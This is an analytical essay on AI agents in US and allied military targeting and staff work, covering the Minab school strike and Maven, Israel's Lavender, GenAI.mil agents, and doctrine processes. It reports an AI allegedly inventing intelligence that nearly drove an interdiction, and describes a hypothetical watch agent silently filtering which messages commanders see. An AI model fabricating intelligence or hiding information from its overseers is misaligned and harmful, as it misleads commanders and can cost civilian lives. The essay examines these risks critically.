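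The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Zee News reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. An initial US military inquiry also found that American forces were likely responsible, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The Trump administration first blamed Iran and has not publicly accepted responsibility.

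The evidence about outdated data is also good, because anonymous US officials and a UN inquiry agree. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. Officials told Bloomberg that some US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

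NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery on which the school did not appear. But the school was already visible from space in 2019, seven years before the strike, and the published accounts don't resolve this discrepancy.

In September, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* quotes the mission as saying that the failure to update the database and verify the building "went beyond mere negligence". The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence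 suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is a separate explanation from the old database entry, but both may have contributed to the strike.

The United States did not answer requests for information from the UN fact-finding mission that reported on its strikes in Iran, so the mission's experts had to work without the American targeting file. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

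### Did AI play a part?

No published finding establishes that AI caused the strike. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. The serious allegation is about how people used the software.

Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Maven's maker, Palantir, denied responsibility for the data and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software had failed. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government remains mainly responsible for the data, but said that what users think such tools do often comes to differ from what the contract says.

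Former military officials and people familiar with the operation, however, told Semafor in March that human error was to blame, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). The New Arab reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but staff repeatedly ignored them for "expediency".

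The CNN and Bloomberg accounts can both be true, since different people may have handled the target at different stages. But they call for different remedies. If staff believed that Maven was checking the age of the data, a written division of labour between staff and software might have corrected them. If they saw a warning and carried on, they needed more time, or a superior willing to delay the list.

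A new manual might not have saved the school, because a suitable rule already existed. Oman Observer reports that when the Defense Intelligence Agency's targeting data is old, intelligence officers are expected to update and verify it with imagery or data from the agency that handles maps and satellite pictures. At Minab, officers under pressure may have failed to follow this rule, partly because the tool's reputation gave them false confidence.

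Cuts to the staff who protect civilians may also have mattered. NDTV reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. The rules didn't require such a review.

The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike could settle some of this. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, according to Oman Observer. Findings went to Central Command in April, but an official told Egypt Independent that the inquiry then needed more time because the failures went back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the inquiry was nearly complete and that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections. The report had still not appeared in early December.

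A second reported failure more closely resembles the errors language models make. In September, three Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to examine an interdiction that US forces aborted, allegedly after Special Operations Command Pacific had circulated intelligence containing something an AI had made up. Gulf News notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either this incident or the AI failure they allege at Minab. If the report is right, it would be useful to know how somebody stopped the operation in time.

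### Time to check, and software that checks

Witnesses at a 16 September hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission warned that targeting may move faster than people can verify it, Military Times reports. They also discussed the limited means of tracing AI's part in a strike that harms civilians. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* names researchers and human rights advocates, including one former officer, but nobody from Central Command or Palantir, who could have described how long a review took.

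Bloomberg's sources said that an urgent order for a massive opening attack left staff less time to finalise targets. This is the best public evidence on how time pressure affected targeting. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from responding to an attack. The United States chose when to start this war. If Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, staff could have used the saved hours to verify the targets.

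Unlike the critics, some targeting experts want more automation, such as the check against public maps that they described to Bloomberg. The Minab strike supports their view, because ordinary satellite images showed the playground and an analyst's note about the site was in a database that nobody had linked to the main one. Software is good at comparing thousands of entries with a second source, a task on which people lose concentration. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag what human reviewers may have missed. According to Zee News, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies, but didn't say how many there were or how many were real errors.

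A flag only helps if somebody has time to act on it, and Central Command had only one specialist. Suppose, for illustration, that such a check flagged one target in 20 and the specialist needed half an hour for each flag. The first day's 1,000 targets would produce 50 flags and 25 hours of work, which one person could finish in a few days before the war began. At the first month's average of about 430 targets a day, the flags would take that person nearly 11 hours every day.

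Officials said that before Minab, some staff wrongly assumed that Maven checked for outdated intelligence. The new functions could also deepen this misunderstanding. Now that Maven does check, staff have a better reason to skip their own check, even for errors that Maven cannot detect. Even so, the experts are probably right that automated checks would catch mistakes like the one at Minab, provided a flagged target stays off the list until a person clears it.

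### Ukraine and Israel

Ukrainian forces have often used software before it was officially approved. Delta, their shared digital map of the battlefield, grew out of work by Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group of drone operators and programmers. Units were using it against the full-scale Russian invasion in 2022, and the government formally approved it for the armed forces in February 2023. A witness at the Washington hearing said software in Ukraine had cut work from hours to minutes, according to Military Times.

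When users can ask developers for a change and get it quickly, many working rules end up in the software. Adding a field to a form changes what every unit reports, and changing permissions changes who sees it. A good method can spread this way far faster than through a printed manual, but a programmer's update may also alter how a headquarters works before anyone has considered whether it should. Stanley praises Ukraine's ability to find battlefield problems and "deploy solutions at the speed of warfare", but the example is cheap drones, whose failures are usually obvious. When an update makes an estimate slightly less reliable, there is no obvious failure for users to notice.

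In Israel, the reported problem is a rule based on a single test. The Washington hearing's record includes Yuval Abraham's April 2024 +972 Magazine article on a system called Lavender. The article relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the software scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and, at its peak, marked about 37,000. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

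According to these officers, the army at first treated Lavender's output as one aid among others. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, staff checked a sample of several hundred names, judged about 90% of them correct, and received permission to use the lists much more widely. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, the system wrongly marked about 3,700.

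The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must independently check whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own directives.

The army's reply and the officers' account don't fully contradict each other, because the reply describes the official rule and the account describes what people did on a busy shift. A directive can require an independent examination even if a unit routinely spends only 20 seconds on it. Outsiders have no logs showing how long analysts usually took. If the officers' account is accurate, though, a single accuracy test set the working standard for thousands of later decisions, and that standard didn't account for the harm caused by the errors it accepted.

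### What the war has not measured

Officials have treated the Iran campaign as proof that the software works. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Hegseth telling senators that AI gives an advantage in "targeting cycles". Stanley told Congress that the question is now how to extend AI-enabled warfare to more than three million users, no longer whether it works. The supporting figures cover users, data, strikes and time saved, but not how often the software's advice was right.

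The strikes also did not bring the result that officials announced. Nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded, O'Connor reports. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who also testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". That is a fair criticism of the leaders, but a war's outcome, good or bad, is poor evidence of how well Maven works, because a targeting tool can work as designed in support of a bad strategy. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely done what they were programmed to do.

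Nobody ran part of the campaign without Maven for comparison. Over the same period, the number of users quadrupled and the civilian-harm staff nearly disappeared. To know whether Maven raised or lowered the rate of mistakes, an analyst would have to separate its effect from the effects of those changes.

The mistakes that become public are also a skewed sample. Journalists and UN experts investigated Minab because so many children died. If a missile destroys an empty warehouse that the database lists as an arms store, the strike may stay in the records as a success. Good targets that the software ranked too low to strike leave even less evidence.

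The Pentagon could learn more from its own files. Analysts who took no part in the campaign could compare a random sample of 300 of the 13,000 targets with imagery from the week of each strike. If they found no wrong entries, the true error rate would very probably be below 1%, which could still mean up to 130 wrong targets. There is no public sign of such a review. Even if one exists, most officers who use Maven would need to see the results before they could adjust how much they trust it.

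The war exposed one danger that the published trials had not tested. In its first days, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley. Stanley describes a response of building more computing capacity, some of it small enough to move with troops and work without a connection. Stanley doesn't say whether any headquarters lost its software during the attacks, or how its staff worked if it did.

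## How does local practice become doctrine, and can it keep pace?

If a headquarters lost its software during the Iran war and found a good way to work without it, other staffs need to know how. The US Army has a formal process for passing on such lessons, but it is slow and starts with a report that most units don't have to write.

### From a brigade's fix to a manual

Suppose that after the river crossing, the brigade's intelligence officer makes a new rule that an agent's summary must show the patrol's original words beside it. The officer adds the rule to the brigade's standing procedures, and it takes effect that night. Several other organisations have to act before the rest of the Army learns it.

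The U.S. Army's regulation for this process, *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022), encourages units to file an after-action report within 90 days of an exercise or operation. Divisions and corps must take part in the program, but a 2018 directive removed that requirement for brigades and smaller units. Army headquarters can still order reports on particular events.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned gathers the reports in a shared database, looks for trends and publishes handbooks. It also sends teams to watch major events and must ensure that lessons reach the people who write doctrine. Much of its work follows an annual plan. Commands propose topics by 31 December for the fiscal year that starts the following October, so a topic can wait nine months before planned collection begins. The center can study urgent matters sooner. Its public titles for the first half of 2026 include several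 on small drones and a guide to training with new technology, but none mentions AI agents. Its restricted site may hold other titles.

The Army's Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate then writes the broad manuals, and specialist centres write the detailed ones. According to the Joint Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), a full revision of a joint doctrine publication should take 300 days, including 90 to write the draft and 120 to collect comments and settle disputes. The Army's main operations manual took longer. The U.S. Army's *Retired GOs help shape tomorrow's Army doctrine* describes a 2021 plan to send an existing draft out for two rounds of comment and publish it about a year later.

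| Stage | Typical time | How the lesson can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| A unit writes a local procedure | Hours to weeks | The officers who wrote it move to other posts |
| The unit reports it | Up to 90 days | A brigade may choose not to report |
| The lessons centre collects it | Up to nine months before planned collection starts | Nobody proposed the topic |
| Writers draft the new text | 90 days for a joint publication | The publication is not due for revision |
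| Other staffs comment | 120 days for a joint publication | A compromise makes a precise rule vague |
| Senior officers approve it | The rest of the 300 days | Units don't read the new edition |

An Army lesson would need about 22 months to enter a joint publication if each stage took its longest time. This excludes any wait for the publication to come up for revision.

Some lessons don't reach the manuals even when they are widely known. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, cite the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used AI to run its targeting with far fewer people. Researchers had described this in 2024, but by December 2025 the Army had not changed its doctrine or the size of its other targeting staffs to match.

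### When lessons spread and when they stay local

In Iraq, American units worked out how to fight insurgents before the Army as an institution did. *Networking to Learn*, a review essay in The Strategy Bridge, draws this conclusion from studies by the scholars Russell and Serena. The Army and Marine Corps published their counterinsurgency manual in December 2006, almost four years after the invasion.

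British brigades in Helmand, Afghanistan, also adapted between 2006 and 2009. The Cove's *Military adaptation and improving war* summarises a study of them by Theo Farrell, who found that an army may improve just by applying its existing routines more thoroughly. In Farrell's theory, units adapt most readily when they might lose, when authority is spread out, when leaders change often and when institutional memory is poor. The last two conditions help because a new commander with no attachment to the old method can drop it quickly, but they also make it easy for the next commander to drop the new method.

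Sergio Catignani's *Coping with Knowledge* (2014) explains why good local learning can stay local. British soldiers often got the knowledge they needed from personal contacts, because the formal system served them badly. This improved units' preparation for deployment, but it also created "adaptation traps" that blocked learning higher up. The brigade at the river could easily fall into one if its intelligence officer emailed the new rule to a friend in the next brigade. The friend could use it that night, and neither would have much reason to file a report.

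Better written procedures may not solve this. In *Battlefield Knowledge and Barracks Reality*, a study of the Dutch army, Tull (2025) considers NATO's model process generally sound and looks for the problem in how member states have adopted it. The University of Greenwich's *Learning under fire* (2025) describes work by John Tull and Tom Dyson that recommends structured handovers between informal and formal learning, and careers that reward learning. In *The Military as a Learning Organisation*, Dyson says that a well-run lessons system helps but does not fix bureaucratic politics or a resistant culture.

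Agents meet most of Farrell's conditions, since many people can build them and staff officers change posts often, but the prospect of losing is missing. An ambush forces a unit to change its methods, while a slightly wrong estimate may go unnoticed. Shortcuts will therefore probably spread faster than warnings, because users notice the time a shortcut saves but not the error that a check would have caught.

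### Tanks, aircraft and early enthusiasts

Wilcox and Pfaff, writing in the Army War College's journal, compare generative AI with the tank and the aeroplane. Armies at first underused both, assigning tanks to infantry units that moved at walking pace and keeping aircraft mainly for reconnaissance. Enthusiasts, on the other hand, expected too much of them. Basil Liddell Hart and J. F. C. Fuller, two British theorists, believed that tanks would make infantry largely obsolete, and the Italian air marshal Giulio Douhet argued that bombers could force a surrender without costly ground battles. Wilcox and Pfaff think these advocates saw what was new about the machines but neglected the doctrine, organisation and supplies needed to use them well.

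The warning applies to some of the claims made for agents, such as cutting targeting from days to seconds. Wilcox and Pfaff's own example is Donovan, a Scale AI planning tool that the War College used in a week-long classified wargame in May 2025. Donovan could not do calculations, so its figures for things such as movement times were guesses. It also could not reason about geography. The program that paid for the licences could not pay for improvements, so the faults remained.

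The comparison with tanks is weaker on how long findings last. A report on a tank's range in 1930 was still true in 1931 because the tank had not changed. The finding about Donovan's arithmetic is much less durable, since an agent that can use a calculator and a mapping tool doesn't have to guess. A rule against staffs using agents for movement tables might have been wise in May 2025 but wasteful a year later.

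According to Nichols, models in 2023 had about an even chance of completing a task that would take a human expert four minutes. By August 2026, they had the same chance with a task that would take the expert more than 16 hours. The length of task they can complete at those odds has therefore doubled roughly every five months, and at that rate it would quadruple during one 300-day revision. These tests don't measure staff work, where progress may be slower, but a manual that listed what agents can't do would still soon be out of date.

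Armies between the world wars also had two decades to argue about tanks but few chances to use them in battle. Staffs use agents every day, so they have far more experience to draw on.

### Two million users

Most of that daily experience comes from GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. It had 80,000 users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million six months later (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Constantin calls them daily users, but other reports say only "users". The platform had almost 1.7 million users at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and the number in a single week passed 2 million in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The weekly figure is better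 evidence of regular use, since a running total would include everyone who tried the platform once.

Many users also build agents. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* describes a tool on the platform that lets people create an agent for unclassified work by describing in ordinary language what it should do. Typical agents summarise action items or draft award submissions. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports more than 100,000 custom agents by July. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* reports more than half a million, including 40,000 in the first week. Google sponsored that article and has an interest in a large number, and the two totals may not count the same thing. If the larger one is right, there is about one agent for every six people in the department.

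Each of these agents in effect contains a local procedure. The person who builds it writes down how to do a job, and a colleague who copies the agent gets the method without reading it. Any mistake in the method spreads just as easily, as with updates to Ukraine's Delta map.

The Pentagon could learn a lot from so much use if somebody studied it. The lessons centre could find the agents that hundreds of people have copied and ask what problem they solve. User numbers alone don't show that. They also mostly reflect office work, where mistakes do little harm and a reader can often spot them. An officer who has seen an agent write 50 good award citations has learned very little about how well it would assess an enemy battalion.

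The models behind the agents keep changing too. GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini and then added xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. The Pentagon announced the addition of ChatGPT in February 2026, and in June OpenAI planned to introduce it in July. A unit's earlier lessons about its agent may no longer hold if the unit switches models or the supplier updates the model. Two units can also use agents with the same name and purpose but different instructions and data, so one unit's advice can mislead the other.

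### Ten convoys, ten successes

Suppose a supply battalion asks an agent every evening for ten days which road its convoy should take, and the convoy arrives each time. The operations officer then writes in the after-action report that the agent chooses routes reliably and that engineers no longer need to check them.

On six of those nights the main road was open and was the obvious choice, so only four nights required a difficult decision. The supplier replaced the model after the seventh night, when two of those four had passed, so the battalion has seen the current version make only two difficult decisions. An agent that chose badly on a quarter of such nights would still get both right 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75).

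The choices may not even have been right. A convoy can get through on a badly chosen road if the enemy happens to be elsewhere that night. Nobody drove the roads the agent rejected, so the battalion never learned whether one of them was safer.

Reports from other units might make matters worse. Suppose 100 battalions each give an agent ten fair tests, and the agent is wrong one time in ten. About 35 battalions will see no errors, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35. Those 35 are probably the most likely to report, since reporting is voluntary at their level and success reflects well on them. The lessons centre could then receive 35 honest accounts of a perfect record. To interpret them, it would need to know how many other battalions had tried the agent.

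### Faster ways to write it down

The Joint Staff has quicker procedures than the 300-day revision. A limited change to an existing publication should take 100 days. An urgent change can warn of a limitation that harms operations. The steps before its final approval should take about six weeks if each uses all the time allowed. A general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank must request an urgent change. A newly discovered fault in a targeting agent would be a good reason to request one, if a suitable publication already exists.

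The Joint Staff can issue a joint doctrine note on a subject that no publication covers. Such a note serves the same purpose as the Air Force's Doctrine Note 25-1. A note normally takes 100 days to write, but the services and commands usually vote on proposals at a conference held about twice a year. A badly timed proposal could therefore take nine months in all to become a note. A note has no authority as doctrine. The Joint Staff reviews each note every year and then moves its contents into a publication, keeps the note or withdraws it.

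A note would suit a rule about staff work, such as keeping the patrol's original words beside the summary. The yearly review is too slow for advice about particular software. A short bulletin that gave the model version and an expiry date would work better, and officers could more easily ignore it once the version had changed.

Army doctrine writers are also using AI. Stenson (2026) reports in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* that they can now search hundreds of texts for a historical example, which could once take days. Other gains have been small. In one case, the author kept only one sentence of the three paragraphs a tool wrote. Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* describes how doctrine writer Lt. Col. Scott McMahan gives the software up to 30 reports and asks what they have in common.

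Faster drafting would save little time overall. If AI halved the 90 days allowed for a joint draft, the revision would still take 255 days. The longest stage is the 120 days in which other staffs comment and argue. Some of that time is useful, because a service that has helped settle a rule is more likely to follow it.

McMahan's method also has a weakness in the convoy case. Software that looked for common points in the 35 glowing reports would find agreement, but it would have no reports from the other 65 battalions. The writers know about simpler errors. McMahan told Task & Purpose that the most common one is an invented source, and Stenson describes a test question that a model took from an outdated manual, which an expert happened to catch. The directorate requires people to review every line.

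AI is also entering the earlier stages. *Transforming Lessons Learned* (Hillner, 2024) describes Quick-Fire, an Army system that collects observations, links them to doctrine and can generate after-action reports. This could put to use many lessons that now sit unread in a database. But it would be unwise to let an agent write the only account of an exercise in which agents advised the staff, because it might leave out the same things the advising agents did.

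Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* goes further, proposing a permanent cycle in which exercises and experiments lead directly to doctrine notes, digital playbooks, updated techniques and better software. The exercises would include jamming, cyberattack, false data and deception. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would sponsor the cycle, the Joint Staff's J-7 directorate would lead it, and the regional commands, service laboratories and the Pentagon's AI office would supply the lessons.

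Scale AI sells such software, so it would gain from a system that kept experiments going and sent the results to suppliers. The proposal still has merit, because Wilcox and Pfaff found that suppliers struggle to get useful feedback from military users, and fewer lessons would be lost if an exercise had to end in a written product. But it sets no deadlines and doesn't say who would independently test a lesson or withdraw one that a model update had made false. The company that supplies the software should not do either job.

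Even if a continuous cycle worked perfectly, monthly changes to the text might leave two majors who took the same course in different years without a shared vocabulary. The cycle should therefore mostly revise techniques, which the Army already keeps separate from its principles.

### Who should own the text?

The J-7 directorate is the obvious candidate because it already manages joint doctrine for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and can get the services to agree on common terms. But it is less likely to know when a supplier has changed a model.

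The Pentagon's AI office should know that sooner, and it understands the technology better. But it leads Agent Network, whose success depends partly on persuading people to use agents, so it would be awkward for the office to write the chapter on when to ignore them. The office also has no vote on joint doctrine. Normally only the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the services and the National Guard Bureau vote, so it must put its case through the Joint Staff.

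The services are closest to the users. They run the schools and write the detailed techniques, and an Army brigade and a Navy ship need different techniques. If each service also defined its own basic terms, a joint headquarters could end up with several meanings of "verified".

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is a poorer fit than its name suggests. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for a first working version. Setting up such a command requires legislation, though the memo says the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

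The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable "unmanned capabilities", which in practice means drones and other robotic systems, not agents that draft intelligence estimates. As a combatant command, it would have a vote on joint doctrine, and it should have a say where an agent directs drones. Making it the owner of the doctrine would delay the work by at least ten months and would probably make advice to commanders a minor topic in a publication about machines.

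The most practical arrangement is for J-7 to write the common terms and principles and for the services to write the techniques. The AI office would keep a list of model changes and known faults that any duty officer could look up. This needs no new organisation, but J-7 would have to give the AI office a formal part in reviewing the text, which J-7's current rules don't provide.

### The case for waiting

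The U.S. Army has deliberately waited to write some of its drone doctrine, fielding the drones first and letting soldiers' experience shape the manuals (U.S. Army, *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'*, 2026). Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine writers, says, "As operational forces gain expertise, we can better determine what the doctrine should say." In March 2026 the Army was still finishing its manual on the tactical use of small drones.

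Writing doctrine too early can do lasting harm. In 1921 the French army issued a provisional instruction on handling large formations. It reflected the slow, controlled battles of 1918, in which tanks supported the infantry. It stayed in force until 1936, and its replacement kept many of the same ideas. France's defeat by faster German armoured forces in 1940 had other causes too, but a generation of French officers had trained under the instruction for a different kind of battle. An early manual on agents could do similar harm if it described the chat windows and approval buttons of 2026 as the proper way to work, because schools would teach that arrangement and suppliers would build it into their software.

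Early doctrine doesn't always last long. The US Army's 1976 operations manual drew so much criticism that the Army replaced its main ideas in 1982. Critics can attack a single flawed text more easily than thousands of private procedures.

The drone policy also depends on soldiers seeing what works, which is easy when a drone crashes or misses its target. The convoy battalion could use its agent for a year and still not know how often it had chosen the wrong road. Waiting for experience makes less sense when users learn so little from it, and meanwhile they build their own practices into each agent they create or copy.

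Waiting makes the most sense for methods that depend on the software, such as how to word a request or how many options to ask for. There is little reason to wait on rules about the staff's own work. The brigade's rule about showing the patrol's original words would still apply after a change of model, so doctrine writers could put it in a note now. The note should still have a date by which someone must renew or withdraw it, so that it doesn't remain provisional for 15 years.

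## How much authority should an agent have?

A doctrine note could require the brigade's staff to show the patrol's original words, but it would also have to limit what agents may do with those words. Military writers disagree about those limits partly because they disagree about what an agent is. Some see it as a tool for the staff, some as a subordinate, and some as a reason to rebuild the headquarters.

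### A tool for the staff

Gallitelli, an Italian Army officer, wants AI to remain a tool because much of what decides a battle is hard to measure. The American analyst Trevor Dupuy included leadership, morale, surprise and even luck in an equation for combat effectiveness, but South African mathematicians later found discrepancies in it. In Vietnam, units inflated their counts of enemy dead to please superiors, and only 2% of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure of success. An agent that reasoned from such figures would reach a bad plan faster, so someone who knows the troops must be free to overrule it.

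*The Agentic Database and Military Command*, an essay from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, favours teams in which AI adds to human judgment and people stay accountable. It rejects the commercial idea of agents as "primary drivers" of the work.

In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025) answer from a Finnish perspective that human planners already oversimplify, because nobody can hold a whole battle in mind. They expect agents to take an active part in designing operations. Their article is theoretical, but Gallitelli's warning applies more to weighted scores than to language models, because one can consider a report that a battalion is exhausted without turning exhaustion into a number, though it may still judge the report badly.

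Calling an agent a tool makes it clear that a person is responsible, but it can also wrongly suggest that the person decides what the agent does next. At the river, the watch agent decided which messages nobody would read.

### A subordinate under command

Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, wants commanders to give agents an intent, qualify them on particular tasks and trust them more as they perform well. He thinks "tool" is the wrong word for software that carries out a mission while its owner is out of reach, but he cares less about the word than about how commanders treat agents. He points out that the Army calls its mine-detection dogs a specialised tool yet assigns dog teams missions and tracks their readiness.

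The most useful part of this view is the record-keeping it proposes. Nichols wants the Pentagon to count its agents like any other force, recording who has authority over them, which missions they are certified for, and how many tasks they have issued that no human wrote. He also proposes giving about six officers an agentic unit each for a year. Each unit would have ten people: a commander, a deputy, a mission commander, a technical certifying officer, a lawyer and five noncommissioned officers. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and avoid lethal force.

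His evidence comes from a hobby. Since 2023 he has run agents on computers in his basement that search for underpriced AI hardware. He admits that only he audits them and that their failures cost him only money. Buying hardware also gives much quicker feedback than planning a military operation.

Comparing agents with human subordinates can also mislead a commander. A captain who has handled ten hard tasks will almost certainly manage an easy one, but an agent may not. A hundred copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas captains make their mistakes independently. Nichols raises this danger himself, and he accepts that an agent cannot be held accountable for how it uses its authority, so the commander bears the whole risk.

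Both views assume that a commander can judge an agent's work. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) consider AI whose advice nobody can explain. Using Ulysses Grant's stalled 1863 campaign against Vicksburg as an example, they ask whether a commander would risk thousands of lives on a strategy that seems certain to fail. A long record of good advice might justify following an unexplained recommendation about fuel, where results come in daily. But commanders would rarely have such a record for the decisions that matter most, such as how to cross a defended river, because brigades seldom face them.

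### A reason to rebuild the staff

Staff sections for intelligence, operations, supply and so on go back to the armies of Napoleon's time. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a report for the think tank CSIS, argues that sections working separately cause delays, and that headquarters have grown cumbersome trying to manage complexity. It proposes three smaller staffs built around agents.

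| Design | How it works | Where it could break |
|---|---|---|
| Networked Staff | Each section keeps a small human team and its own agent, and the agents pass work to one another | The links between agents |
| Relational Staff | Rival teams of agents each write a whole plan, and the commander or a few officers choose among them | The few people who choose, whom an enemy could overload or kill |
| Adaptive Staff | A small staff directs planning agents, while other agents feed back changes in supplies, readiness and the enemy | Constant revision, which can delay or confuse decisions |

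At the river, the Relational Staff might have helped most. The commander could have told one team of agents to plan a strike on the quarry and another to plan a crossing without a strike. But if both teams had used the same filtered feed, neither would have known about the families.

The report favors the Adaptive Staff, but its evidence is weak. Three language models (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) scored the three designs against a Chinese blockade, a missile and air campaign, and a landing. The Adaptive Staff averaged 4.39, the Relational Staff 3.90 and the Networked Staff 3.59. The differences were statistically significant, but this shows only that the models consistently scored one description higher than another. Officers discussed the models' output in three workshops of about ten people each, but no staff tried any of the three designs.

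The figures are also somewhat inconsistent. The Adaptive Staff's published scores for the three campaigns average about 4.23, which would still put it first overall. But the report's summary says it led in every scenario, while the appendix shows the Relational Staff winning the landing by 4.60 to 4.23. The models didn't score an ordinary staff, so the exercise can't support the claim that the new designs would do better than the old one. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and mainly want the Pentagon to run real experiments, which is sensible.

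Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* has ties to two organizations with an interest in a larger role for agents. Strohmeyer directs agentic warfare at Scale AI, and CSIS's page for the report lists the Pentagon's CDAO, which now leads Agent Network, as the only direct sponsor.

Wilcox and Metcalf reply that models which calculate and remember unreliably are a poor basis for reorganising a staff. That objection has weakened as agents have improved. But officers still come to understand a plan by making it, and Jensen and Strohmeyer concede that agents put this benefit at risk. Smaller staffs are also less able to do the work themselves when agents are unavailable. If the brigade cut its intelligence section from twelve people to three and then lost its network, each person would have to read 200 of the night's 600 messages instead of 50.

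### Mission command

Any limit on agents has to fit the way the US Army already delegates. Under mission command, a commander states an intent and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. If a brigade commander orders two battalions to cross a river by dawn, a battalion commander who finds the chosen bank mined can cross elsewhere without waiting for permission. The idea comes from Prussian reformers who saw, after Napoleon's victory at Jena, that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did.

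The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and they must identify the decisions they will keep for themselves.

Wilcox and Metcalf, who teach at the Army War College and defend this approach, think agents undermine it. Army doctrine separates the art of command, which covers judgment and leadership, from the science of control, which covers procedures and information systems. They accept that AI can help with control, but fear that armies will perfect it while judgment declines, until commanders oversee a process they can't follow. An officer who receives a finished plan has less reason to treat the problem as their own. Wilcox and Metcalf therefore want planners to think before they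 consult the software, and to stop using it whenever they no longer understand the plan. One War College team that started with the software's plan ran into this problem.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that AI can support mission command. They think a good command system sends a lot of information up and only short, relevant guidance down. They cite research that extra information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. AI could condense reports for headquarters and pick out what a platoon leader needs, so that junior officers could act without reading everything. They concede that generals may be tempted to use the same systems to micromanage, and that people who trust AI too much could, in practice, let it take command.

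Matei and Reed open with a scene that shows a weakness in their argument. A Ukrainian captain at Bakhmut sees one alert about a suspected armoured column, requests a strike without studying the full feeds, and watches it hit the ravine. Matei and Reed present this as mission command at its best. But the captain, like the commander at the river, has no way of knowing what the software left out. The U.S. Army's manual also calls for information to reach the lowest possible level so that subordinates can make informed decisions. A system that sends down only conclusions could leave subordinates free to act without the knowledge they need to act well.

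Neither article tests its claim, and the effect probably depends on how a headquarters sets up its agents. The same software could let a battalion commander see that the far bank is mined, or let a general direct every platoon.

The manual's idea of mutual trust is hard to apply to agents because that trust rests on character and shared hardship. Its guidance on control is more useful. Commanders are to tighten or loosen control according to the risk, the legal and ethical ambiguity, the unit's training and how closely it must coordinate with other units. They could apply most of these factors to an agent.

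### What the approval button misses

The term "a human in the loop" is of little use for describing how agents advise commanders, because it covers only the last step, the human's approval. At the river, the commander approved the strike but saw only the information the agents had selected.

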